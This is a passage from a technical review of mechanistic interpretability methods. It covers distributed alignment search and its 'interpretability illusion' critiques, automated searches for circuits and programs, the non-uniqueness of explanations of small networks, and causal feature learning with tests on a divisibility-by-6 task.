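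Makelov and colleagues called such cases an "interpretability illusion" in a 2024 paper. Zhengxuan Wu, who led the Alpaca study, and several colleagues replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) summarises the exchange and adds that the disagreement partly depends on the definition of a cause. On one definition, the diagonal counts as a cause because changing it changes the output. A stricter definition also requires a cause to be part of what happens on ordinary inputs.

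Untrained networks provide another check, because they have learned no algorithm. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that answered the equality task at chance. In small networks, DAS could not raise IIA. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 numbers in the input, IIA rose above chance, because a large random layer contains many directions, some of which happen to have useful effects.

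Wu and colleagues did the same with a random version of LLaMA, the model on which Alpaca is based. The best IIA was 69%, about the same as the 66% from always predicting the most common label. They also found directions that made the network output "dog" and "give" instead of yes and no. On the altered prompts on which Alpaca's alignments had succeeded, IIA for the random network fell to 0%.

### What an unrestricted map can do

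The definition of abstraction allows any invertible map, not just a rotation, and some networks do store information in ways a rotation cannot separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in layers of different magnitude, like an onion. It therefore seems natural to let DAS learn curved maps as well.

Sutter and colleagues prove that removing the restriction entirely makes the test trivial. Their theorem concerns a network and any algorithm that gives the right answers to the same task. It has five assumptions:

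1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them. All finite texts meet this condition.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer. The network loses no information about its input along the way.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. We can assign one neuron to each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the layers, and have at least one neuron left over in every layer.
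5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these conditions, each layer always has an invertible map that aligns the algorithm with the network perfectly. With these maps, every interchange intervention gives the predicted output, including those that swap several variables or take a value from a run that already contains a swap.

The proof works because such a map can contain the algorithm. By the second assumption, the activations identify the input, so the map can compute any variable's value from them and store it in its own coordinate. The other coordinates keep the rest of the information. After a swap, the coordinates describe a mixture, such as the base 1, 1, 1, 0 with X3 taken from a source where it is 0. The inverse map, which turns this mixture back into activations, can compute that the rival algorithm now compares 0 with 0 and outputs True, and return activations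 that make the rest of the network output True. Such activations exist by the third assumption. The network gives the predicted answer although it has never compared X3 with X4 in the way the rival describes.

This result does not apply to the hand-built network, which violates the second assumption. If X3 and X4 match, h3 and h4 are both 0, whether the two inputs were 0 or 1. No map can therefore recover X3 from the first hidden row, so the rival fails for every possible alignment with that row. Large language models rarely discard information this completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the standard type of language model) almost always satisfies the second assumption before training. They also cite evidence that this assumption holds approximately in practice, but acknowledge that the third assumption can fail in some networks.

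With an unrestricted map, interventions may also no longer distinguish two models that they distinguished earlier. In the rival with variables D1 and D2, D2 is computed directly from all four objects and gives the final answer, so flipping D1 has no effect. But B2 always equals [D1 = D2], so D1 and D2 together contain the same information as B1 and B2. Geiger, Harding and Icard use this to translate the rival into the three-gate model. Setting B1 to True then means setting D1 to True and replacing the rule for D2 with [A3 = A4]. A rotation cannot make this translation, because [D1 = D2] is not a linear function of D1 and D2.

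### Alignments with untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map. The first left the neurons unchanged, the second was the rotation from DAS, and the third was a reversible network, a neural network whose input can be computed exactly from its output. They could make the reversible network more powerful by adding layers or widening them.

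They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. Replacing the rotations with a ten-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect scores in all three layers, which removed the evidence that only the early layers held the two equality variables. The most powerful map scored above 80% on an untrained network. Scores for the model that stores the first object stayed near 50% even with the reversible network. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the map was too weak to use it.

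The larger experiment used Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can download at many stages of training. In the task, two people find something, one gives it away, and the language model has to name the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is Juana. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

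With a reversible network as the map, this algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models still had not learned the task after training, but the algorithm aligned with them too, though less well. The experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A reversible map with eight layers achieved near-perfect IIA throughout training, including before that point. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later in training. The scores for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

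This pattern suggests that training makes the variable easier to reach, and that the complexity of the map needed for a good score is informative. Sutter and colleagues tend to read the rotation results as support for linear storage, but say they cannot justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a rotation may do part of the task itself.

Researchers had a similar argument about probes, since a powerful enough classifier can learn a task from activations that merely contain the input. They proposed, among other things, testing how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but they never agreed on the right trade-off between the two. Interchange interventions were meant to avoid the problem by testing what the network uses, but the problem returns when the alignment map is powerful.

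### Which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem does not imply that a program could learn the map in the proof from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The map in the proof requires perfect knowledge of the network and of every input, which they describe as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained and tested on separate sets of names in the Pythia task, IIA on the new names was low.

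Ordinary held-out data may not be enough to expose the problem. In their main experiments, the researchers measured IIA on held-out inputs that resembled the map's training data, and it still reached 100% on untrained models. The map failed when the names changed, just as the alignments with random LLaMA failed when the prompts changed. Researchers therefore have to decide which changes should leave the variable intact. For an algorithm that tracks who gave the mango away, changing the order of the names should make a difference, but using a new name should not.

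Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if we may choose the mapping freely. For one fixed and fully specified behaviour, they are willing to say that the network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. We can use the map to intervene on the network and produce the effects that the algorithm predicts, and on a widely held view of causal explanation, an explanation should provide this kind of control.

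Geiger, Harding and Icard want more from an explanation when the behaviour is open-ended. We usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to predict the rest. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. This prediction depends on the arrows producing the right values of the same internal variables. A map built around a fixed list of inputs gives no reason to expect that they will. The researchers therefore propose to judge maps by whether the resulting explanation generalises and predicts new behaviour. The right class of maps may differ between brains and artificial networks.

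On this view, the restriction to rotations needs evidence like any other assumption. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as the price task with the amount given in Turkish lira. They also knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. This is weak evidence that no such cases exist, since most searches have used linear methods.

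The carried digit shows why the choice matters. Mueller and colleagues hope that a richer class of maps will find it where DAS did not. A reversible network might well achieve a high IIA on two-digit sums, but the network itself could be calculating the carry from the digits. To count as evidence about Llama, the same map would have to work on sums outside the map's training data, such as sums with combinations of digits missing from that data. It should also do much worse on an untrained copy of Llama.

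## Searching a set of candidate models

With DAS, a person still has to propose each causal model, as Wu and colleagues did for the four in the Alpaca study. Automated hypothesis search makes the same kind of comparison with a larger set of models and less work by hand:

1. The researcher defines a candidate space, the set of high-level models that the search may return.
2. A program generates models from this space.
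3. For each model, the program looks for the best alignment with the network, for example by running DAS at many locations.
4. It scores the aligned models, usually by IIA, and keeps the best one.

If S is the candidate space and A is the set of permitted alignments, the search returns the model H in S with the highest value of

score(H) = max over a in A of IIA(H, a).

When S has one member, the search reduces to testing a single posited model, which is accepted or rejected on its score alone. With a larger S, the search returns a best-scoring model even if every candidate is wrong, so that model still needs a high score to be accepted. A high score is not sufficient, because a model with no intermediate steps gets a perfect IIA on any network that solves the task. Such a model would win or tie every search unless the selection criterion also favoured models that describe more of the network's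 intermediate computation.

### Different models for different inputs

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) measured the strength of a causal model as a hypothesis and searched for combinations of simple causal models. They trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The seven candidate causal models each had one intermediate variable, which stored one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

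DAS could locate each number separately up to layer 4, and by layer 11 it could locate only the total. In the layers between, the candidate models that add two numbers first had middling scores. The best of these adds X and Y first, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and cannot use Z while it processes Y.

A middling score is hard to interpret. The model may be slightly wrong everywhere, or right for some inputs and wrong for others. Pîslar and colleagues explored the second possibility with a combined model, which uses one variable for some inputs and a different variable for the rest. A program assigns the inputs as follows:

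1. For each simple model, it tests every pair of inputs in both directions. The pair scores 1 if both swaps give the predicted answer, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. It ranks the inputs by how well they did, and adds them to a group one at a time for as long as the group's average stays above a threshold.
3. The model with the largest group keeps those inputs, and the program repeats the process with the inputs that remain.
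4. Any inputs left at the end go to the model that stores only the total, which makes no claim about intermediate steps.

The threshold sets the faithfulness of the explanation, measured by IIA. The explanation's strength is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every input to the model that stores X + Y gives full strength but a lower IIA. In their earlier BERT study, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest group of inputs with no failed swaps, which amounts to a threshold of 100%.

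In layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than any of their parts at thresholds of 90% and above, but not at 80%. The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not ((not X) and Y)", with 64 possible inputs and 13 simple models. At a threshold of 100%, single models covered at most half of the inputs in layer 10, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

As a baseline for these figures, suppose the swapped subspace had no effect on the output. The model that stores X would still pass every swap among the 32 inputs where X is True, because replacing True with True should change nothing. It would therefore cover 50% of the inputs. A second model could cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, bringing the total to 75%. The first combination did no better than this baseline, but the second did. A subspace with no effect would also have an IIA of 75% over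 all the inputs, only five percentage points below the lowest threshold of 80%.

The method also never tests swaps between inputs in different groups, and it gives no rule for assigning a new input to a group. *Bucketing the Good Apples* adds one by training a classifier to predict an unseen input's group. The groups can then suggest a missing variable. In one test, the researchers trained GPT-2 Small to compute (o1 and o2) or o3, where each variable is True or False. They began with a high-level model that had only the final answer, and DAS found an early location where this model scored about 78%.

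The inputs there fell into two groups, according to whether "o1 and o2" was True. The researchers added this as a variable and found a nearly perfect alignment for it elsewhere. Repeating the process at another location where the alignment was imperfect led them to o1. The search thus used the failures of earlier candidates to build new ones. But the researchers already knew the formula, and they described the groups with the truth values of o1, o2 and o3. A classifier using features learned from the network's activations drew nearly the same boundary, although such features are unlabeled.

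### Circuits without variables

Researchers can also search for the parts of a network that matter for a task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher chooses a task, a set of prompts, and a second set that lacks the relevant information. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the second set, the first year ends in 01, so almost any two-digit number is a valid completion.

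ACDC treats the network as a graph of attention heads and other components, and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from an altered prompt and measures how much the network's predictions change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. For the task with years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

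The result is a circuit, which has no high-level variables. It may show that one head sends information to another, but not whether that information is the year, its last two digits or something else. Conmy and colleagues leave it to the researcher to work out what the information represents. ACDC therefore searches a space of subgraphs rather than the space of causal models that hypothesis search covers. A circuit can still narrow down where to look for a variable.

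The search is also sensitive to its settings. On two small transformers built from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced signals with those from altered prompts, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one case the result also depended on the order in which it visited the connections. Later methods also return a subgraph, but they consider many connections at once by learning a gate for every connection and penalising open gates.

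Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, point out that a circuit, unlike an algorithm, usually applies to only one sentence template or input length. If a network copies a list by finding the previous occurrence of the current item, the circuit needs a connection to every position where that item might be. A program can express the same operation as one instruction that works for lists of any length.

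### Searching for a program

A program extracted from a network is a complete high-level model because it has both variables and rules. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted programs using MIPS, a method for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights, groups the internal states into clusters, and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers. Finally, it searches for short formulas that describe how the labels change at each step.

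For the addition of two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, a and b. If c and d are the next digits to add, the extracted rules are:

new a = b XOR c XOR d

new b = [b + c + d > 1]

Here a is the output digit and b is the carried digit. MIPS found the carry without being given it as a hypothesis. DAS could not isolate this variable in Llama, but a tiny network trained only on addition is a much easier case.

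MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, a set that excluded tasks the networks failed to learn. Extracting the programs involves several searches, including one over about 75 million combinations of network widths and depths, although Michaud and colleagues call the approach "search-free" because the network learns the algorithm during training. MIPS fails when the answer is not among the candidates it considers. For instance, networks that found the most common number in a list stored continuous quantities, which MIPS could not label with bits or whole numbers.

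Huang and colleagues rewrite entire small transformers with a standard design as programs in a version of RASP, a language whose instructions mirror the operations of a transformer. The translation is exact if one can replace a rescaling step in each layer with a linear one, but the program is enormous. They then delete everything that has little effect on the output and try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations from a library.

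Researchers converted a four-layer network that finds the most common character in a string into a program of 16,201,616 lines, then reduced the program to three lines. The short program computes how often each character has occurred and uses these frequencies as the scores for its answer. A one-layer network gave an equivalent program.

Huang and colleagues accepted a program if it matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. They found such programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks generalized to inputs longer than those in training, but for none of the three on which networks did not. For formal languages, such as strings of balanced brackets, they found programs for 9 of the 14 on which networks generalized and for none of the other 3. They take the failures as a sign that those networks contain no short program, but acknowledge that the method can miss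 one, for example if the rescaling step is hard to replace.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, make extraction easier by restricting the network before training. In their transformer, each attention head copies a value from one position, and each small computing unit usually combines two numbers. After training, they check whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back or selects the largest or smallest recent value, and they search for a formula for each unit. The results were comparable to those of MIPS on tasks used to test both methods. Different restrictions led to different but equivalent programs, so the extracted algorithm partly reflects the design of the network.

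The choice of score matters as much as the choice of candidate space. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines networks that can be converted directly into programs. On a task that ranks items by frequency, the best network got 82.89% of individual output tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers. A search that scored candidates by correct tokens would rate this network's program much more highly than a search that scored them by correct answers.

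Language models can also write the candidates. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used one to write Python programs that imitate an attention head's attention pattern. They generated fewer than 4,000 candidates, at a cost of about $150, and obtained one program for each of 1,664 heads in four models. For 95.8% of GPT-2 heads, a program written for another head fit better than the one written for that head, so much of the benefit came from choosing among many programs.

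A program could fit a head well without capturing anything important. In TinyLlama, a small language model, replacing the best-matched heads with programs, up to roughly a quarter of all heads, did about as much damage as deleting them. Many of these heads seem to contribute little, so the test could hardly show that a program was wrong.

### Testing every explanation of a small network

Most searches cover only part of their candidate space. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could examine every explanation in a set. Their main example was XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched for explanations in two orders.

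When they looked for the location first, they listed every circuit that could compute XOR after they deleted the rest of the network. They then listed the ways to read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. When they looked for the algorithm first, they took logical formulas for XOR and searched the network for alignments with an IIA of 100%. They report detailed counts for two networks:

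| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR | 85 | 59 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas with a perfect alignment | 2 | 4 |
| Perfect alignments in total | 159 | 12 |

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

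Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, even when researchers prefer the simplest one. They leave open whether uniqueness is necessary. Researchers who want a unique explanation could require it to account for every state of the network, including the parts it leaves out, or combine several kinds of evidence. Researchers could instead accept any explanation that helps them predict and control the network.

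The tests were lenient in some respects. XOR has only four inputs, so the tests covered only 16 swaps per variable, and the search that began with circuits used no interchange interventions. The four successful formulas in the second network all use the same two facts: whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. Two differ only in whether a neuron stores a fact or its negation, and the other two add a redundant step. The count of four therefore overstates how much the explanations differ, although the same formula could also fit in several places.

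### Why several models can pass

In the equality task, the three-gate model and the rival that stores D1 = [A1 = A2] and the final answer D2 describe the same computation with different variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard translate the rival into the three-gate model by setting

B1 = D1 and B2 = [D1 = D2].

This is an exact transformation, but an intervention on one variable in one model can correspond to a more complicated change in the other.

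In the hand-built network, the base 1, 1, 1, 0 gives False. If we replace its h1 and h2 with those from a source whose first pair differs, such as 1, 0, 0, 0, the network gives True, as it would if neither pair matched. The three-gate model predicts this result. The rival predicts False, because changing D1 does not affect D2. Over all 256 combinations of base and source, the rival's D1 has an IIA of only 50% at this location.

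But we could define the swap differently for the rival model. If we change D1 but keep D2 False, the second pair must now match, because B2 = [D1 = D2], so we also set h3 and h4 to 0. The network then outputs False, as the rival model predicts, and the same method works for every other pair of inputs. A search that permits such swaps will therefore accept both models, while one that swaps only fixed groups of neurons will accept only the three-gate model.

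The number of equivalent descriptions grows with the number of variables. Two True-or-False variables have four joint states, and there are three ways to describe those states with two such variables if we ignore the order of the variables and whether each is negated. With three variables, there are 840 ways.

The same choice arises when MIPS labels clusters with bits. It tries every possible labelling and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Simplifying the weights has a similar effect. Without this step, MIPS turned a network that added the last five numbers in a list into a program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the program had five variables that each stored one of the last five numbers.

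### The cost of a larger space

Each new model requires a new search for its location in the network. For the sum of three numbers, Pîslar and colleagues trained 216 alignments, one for each combination of six causal models, 12 layers and three subspace sizes. They trained another 96 to try smaller subspaces for two of the models. Testing one aligned model on every ordered pair of their 1,000 inputs then takes 999,000 swaps. *PLOT* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to find locations. It compares the effects of changing each high-level variable with the effects of changing each part of the network, and matches all the variables to locations together. Each model then takes less computation to test, but the number of models to test stays the same.

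The number of candidate models is the larger problem. In the equality task with objects coded as 0 or 1, there are 16 possible inputs, so a true-or-false variable could follow any of 2^16 = 65,536 rules. This gives about two billion pairs of variables, including pairs that aren't enough to compute the answer. At one minute per pair, testing them all would take about 4,000 years on one machine. Pîslar and colleagues note that the full space is infinite, since one can always add useless steps to an algorithm.

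Every practical search leaves some candidates untested. Méloux and colleagues limited the depth of their formulas, and MIPS limits the operations that a formula may contain. ACDC considers each connection once instead of testing every subgraph, because 32,000 connections allow 2^32,000 subgraphs. The program that assigns inputs to models chooses one group of inputs at a time, because there are more than 10^845 ways to divide 1,000 inputs among seven models. Such a step-by-step search can miss a better combination.

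Faster computers would help with some of these searches, but not when nobody can list the candidate models, as in Saulus and colleagues' protein-folding example.

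## Inferring high-level variables without a candidate model

When nobody can list the candidate models, a program has to build the high-level variables from the low-level ones, which requires a principle for deciding which differences between low-level states matter. Causal feature learning groups two low-level states together if intervening to produce either one has the same effect.

### Grouping states by their effects

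Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed the method to find out what in an image causes a person, animal or machine to behave in a certain way. The pixels are the micro-variables, and the behaviour T is the target. Two images i and j belong to the same group if

P(T | image set to i) = P(T | image set to j).

The groups become the values of a single new variable, called a macro-variable. The target and the results of the interventions determine this variable, so nobody has to propose it.

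For example, in the hierarchical equality task with three shapes, we can treat the first two objects as the micro-variables and the final answer as the target, and choose the other two objects at random. The first pair has nine possible states. In the three states where its objects match, the answer is True with probability 1/3, since the second pair must match too. In the other six, the probability is 2/3. Grouping the states by this probability gives the two values of B1, so we recover the variable "the first two objects are the same" without having proposed it.

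This worked because we started with the right pair of objects. If we group the states of the first and third objects instead, the answer is True with probability 5/9 in all nine states, so the method finds no cause. If we group the states of all four objects, we get one group where the answer is True and one where it is False, which just reproduces the output. The result also depends on the target. With two shapes instead of three, both probabilities for the first pair are 1/2, so the method misses B1 even though it affects every answer. To recover B1, we would need a more detailed target, such as the answer together with the second pair of objects. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) makes this dependence explicit by defining each grouping of a cause's states with respect to a chosen effect.

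Grouping states by what they predict can give a different result from grouping them by what they cause. In one of Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt's examples, a horizontal bar in an image makes a behaviour more likely. A hidden factor both adds a vertical bar to the image and makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars therefore predict the behaviour, but adding a vertical bar doesn't make it more likely. Probes and interchange interventions on a neural network differ in the same way, because a probe tests what the network's activations predict and an interchange intervention tests what changing them does.

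Observational data can still reduce the number of experiments needed. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in a vanishingly small set of cases, images that give the same prediction about the behaviour also have the same causal effect on it. Researchers can therefore group images by prediction, intervene with one image from each group, and merge the groups that have the same effect.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, extended the method to cases where nobody has defined the target behaviour. They simulated 100 neurons responding to 10,000 images. A horizontal bar in an image made half of the neurons pulse together, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a 30 Hz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The other half sometimes fired in a rhythm unrelated to the image.

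The program estimated how likely each response was after each image. It then grouped images with the same effects, and responses with the same causes. It recovered four kinds of image (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both, neither) and the four matching kinds of response. Clustering the responses by similarity alone would have split each kind of response in two, depending on whether the unrelated neurons were firing in a rhythm.

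A single cause with four values is not yet a model with separate variables, so a second program looks for coarser cause-effect pairs, such as "horizontal bar" as the cause of "pulse" whether or not there is a vertical bar. Almost no possible system has such pairs, so finding some that act independently is strong evidence of separate mechanisms. But the program tries every way to group the values of the effect, and the number of groupings grows quickly, from 15 for four values to 115,975 for ten.

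People still decided that the images were the cause and the neurons the effect. They also included equal numbers of the four kinds of image, which they could do only because they already knew the answer. Chalupka and colleagues say that the last step, merging the remaining clusters, is best done by hand in practice.

### What researchers give the program

Some later methods still use a chosen target but handle continuous quantities. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) reduces a set of masses connected by springs to the path of their centre of mass. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider et al., 2025) applies a similar method to trained controllers, including one for a robot that plays table tennis. The method adds small random changes to the controller's actions, uses the total reward as the target, and learns one high-level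 cause that summarises how the states and actions affect the reward.

Many such summaries may be consistent with the interventions. Kekić and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of systems with additive noise, at most one exact solution gives the cause some effect, ignoring differences in scale and zero point. The proof does not guarantee that an exact solution exists. It also relies on fixing the form of the high-level model in advance, as one cause with a linear effect on the target.

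Other methods learn only the map between two levels. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) does this for two causal models of the same system, with battery manufacturing as its real-world example. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) needs only ordinary data from both levels and partial knowledge of which low-level variables belong to which high-level ones, such as which brain regions lie in which lobe. The best map is not unique. In the linear version, reversing the sign of every entry in the map gives an equally good fit. Like DAS, these methods are given the high-level variables and do not search for them.

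Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, assume no information about the high-level model. They point out that several consistent abstractions typically exist in this setting, so choosing one requires a further criterion. They add a second training objective that, like principal component analysis, favours the directions in which the data vary most, which the consistency condition alone would not do.

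A variable is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to differences that do not matter, such as the order of the variables. The available interventions limit what is identifiable. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (2025) considers pairs of observations made before and after an unknown intervention. An earlier result showed how to recover every hidden variable, but it required interventions that could change each one by itself. If two variables always change together, we cannot separate them using such data, and the most detailed model we can recover treats them as one.

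### Factors between groups of neurons

Saulus and colleagues also start from only the low-level variables, without choosing a target. Their main assumption is that the causal graph of these variables has low rank, meaning that a small number of hidden factors account for all its arrows. Every arrow from one neuron to another passes through a factor. The first neuron affects the factor, which affects the second neuron. Neurons connected to the same factors therefore have the same causes or effects.

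Let A be a matrix with A_ij = 1 if neuron i influences neuron j, and 0 otherwise. Let Q_ik = 1 if neuron i feeds factor k, and R_jk = 1 if factor k feeds neuron j. The assumption is that

A = Q ◇ Rᵀ,

where the symbol ◇ means that A_ij = 1 if Q_ik and R_jk are both 1 for at least one factor k.

For example, suppose that neurons 1, 2 and 3 are in one layer and neurons 4, 5 and 6 in the next. Factor Z1 takes its input from neurons 1 and 2 and feeds neurons 4 and 5. Factor Z2 takes its input from neurons 2 and 3 and feeds neurons 5 and 6. The arrows between the neurons are then:

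| | To 4 | To 5 | To 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In general, we cannot recover the factors from the arrows. For example, splitting Z1 into two factors with the same connections would not change any arrow. Saulus and colleagues rule this out by requiring each factor to have anchors. An in-anchor is a neuron that feeds only that factor, and an out-anchor is a neuron fed only by that factor. Here neurons 1 and 4 are the anchors of Z1, and neurons 3 and 6 are the anchors of Z2.

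The row for an in-anchor shows exactly which neurons its factor feeds. We can find these rows without knowing the anchors, because they are the non-empty rows that do not contain a smaller non-empty row. The row for neuron 2 contains both other rows, so neuron 2 is not an anchor. The columns work the same way, and those for neurons 4 and 6 show that one factor takes input from neurons 1 and 2 and the other from neurons 2 and 3.

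Constructive abstraction assigns each neuron to at most one high-level variable, but here neurons 2 and 5 connect to both factors. Allowing this overlap suits networks in which many neurons contribute to several concepts, provided that a few contribute to only one.

Saulus and colleagues prove four main results:

1. If the factors connect the neurons in this way, a model that contains only the factors is a causal abstraction of the model that contains only the neurons. This holds for every distribution of inputs.
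2. If every factor has an in-anchor and an out-anchor, the matrices Q and R are unique, except for the order of the factors.
3. The values of the factors are not unique, since we can re-code a factor with any invertible function and adjust the rules to match. If each factor is a linear function of the neurons that feed it, only its scale and zero point remain free.
4. If the learned rules cannot magnify small errors without limit, the training score sets a ceiling on the learned model's average deviation from an exact abstraction, and the ceiling falls as the score improves.

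The interventions in the first result differ from those in earlier sections. Setting one neuron to a constant replaces only that neuron's contribution to a factor's rule. An intervention sets the whole factor to a chosen value only if it fixes every neuron that feeds the factor.

The second result takes the arrows as given, but a program has to learn them from data. To do this, Saulus and colleagues rely on a 2022 result by Romain Lopez and colleagues. That result requires every factor to have at least two inputs. It also assumes that no unobserved variable influences two of the observed ones, and that effects do not cancel in a way that hides an arrow.

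### Learning the factors

The program learns a graph Φ, which describes the links between neurons and factors, and a set of rules Θ for computing the factors from the neurons and the neurons from the factors. It looks for the graph and rules that maximise

S(Φ, Θ) = average of Σ log p(x_j | parents of neuron j),

where x_j is the activation of neuron j. The sum leaves out any neuron that an intervention has set. In other words, the program tries to predict each neuron from earlier neurons, but the information has to pass through a few factors.

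The solution must also satisfy three constraints. The graph cannot contain a cycle, which in a layered network means that every neuron feeding a factor is in an earlier layer than every neuron the factor feeds. Every factor must have both kinds of anchor. The links can connect at most a chosen share of the possible pairs of neurons and factors, which the researchers set at 20%.

Saulus and colleagues first tested the program on artificial systems with known factors. They matched each learned factor to a true one and averaged the correlations, with 1 as a perfect score. In 13 settings where at least one of the two kinds of rule was linear, the average was 0.83, with individual settings ranging from 0.73 to 0.93. The systems had 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors.

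Even thoroughly mixed factors score well on this measure, which makes a score of 0.83 less impressive. In six of these settings, randomly rotating the true factors still gave scores between 0.64 and 0.70, though the learned factors scored higher in every case. When both kinds of rule were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The theory predicts a drop here, because it allows any invertible re-coding of the factors. A measure that also detects curved relationships gave 0.70 for the smaller systems and 0.79 for the larger ones.

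In one linear setting, the program scored 0.83 without any interventional data, about the same as with it. However, the data satisfied the method's main assumptions. The researchers had built anchors into every system and given the program the correct number of factors.

### The divisibility test

For a test on trained networks, Saulus and colleagues chose a task with an obvious algorithm, deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. A number is divisible by 6 if it is divisible by both 2, which can be checked from the last digit, and 3, which can be checked from the sum of the digits. They trained five small networks on numbers below one million until the networks were almost always right. Each had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, 96 in total.

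The researchers set each neuron in turn to values it had taken on other inputs and recorded the effect on later neurons. This gave 48,000 examples, and they added 200,000 recorded without intervention. They let the program use either two or three factors, and reported the results for three. They then compared the learned factors with four concepts they expected to find, and with divisibility by 5, 7 and 11 as controls. On the measure that detects curved relationships, the average score was 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for the controls.

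The scores for individual concepts varied much more. The table gives the best match among the factors, averaged over the five networks.

| Concept | Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | Measure that detects curved relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

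The clearest success is divisibility by 2. The evidence for the other half of the algorithm is weak, because the sum of the digits scored about the same as divisibility by 5. The three highest scores in the last column average only 0.58, so the overall figure of 0.72 looks better than the individual scores.

Beating the controls also does not show that the program found an intermediate step, because a factor that held only the network's final answer would beat them too. Whether a number is divisible by 6 has almost nothing to do with whether it is divisible by 5, 7 or 11, so such a factor would have a correlation of about 0 with the controls, but 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3. The correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2 is better evidence because it is well above 0.45.

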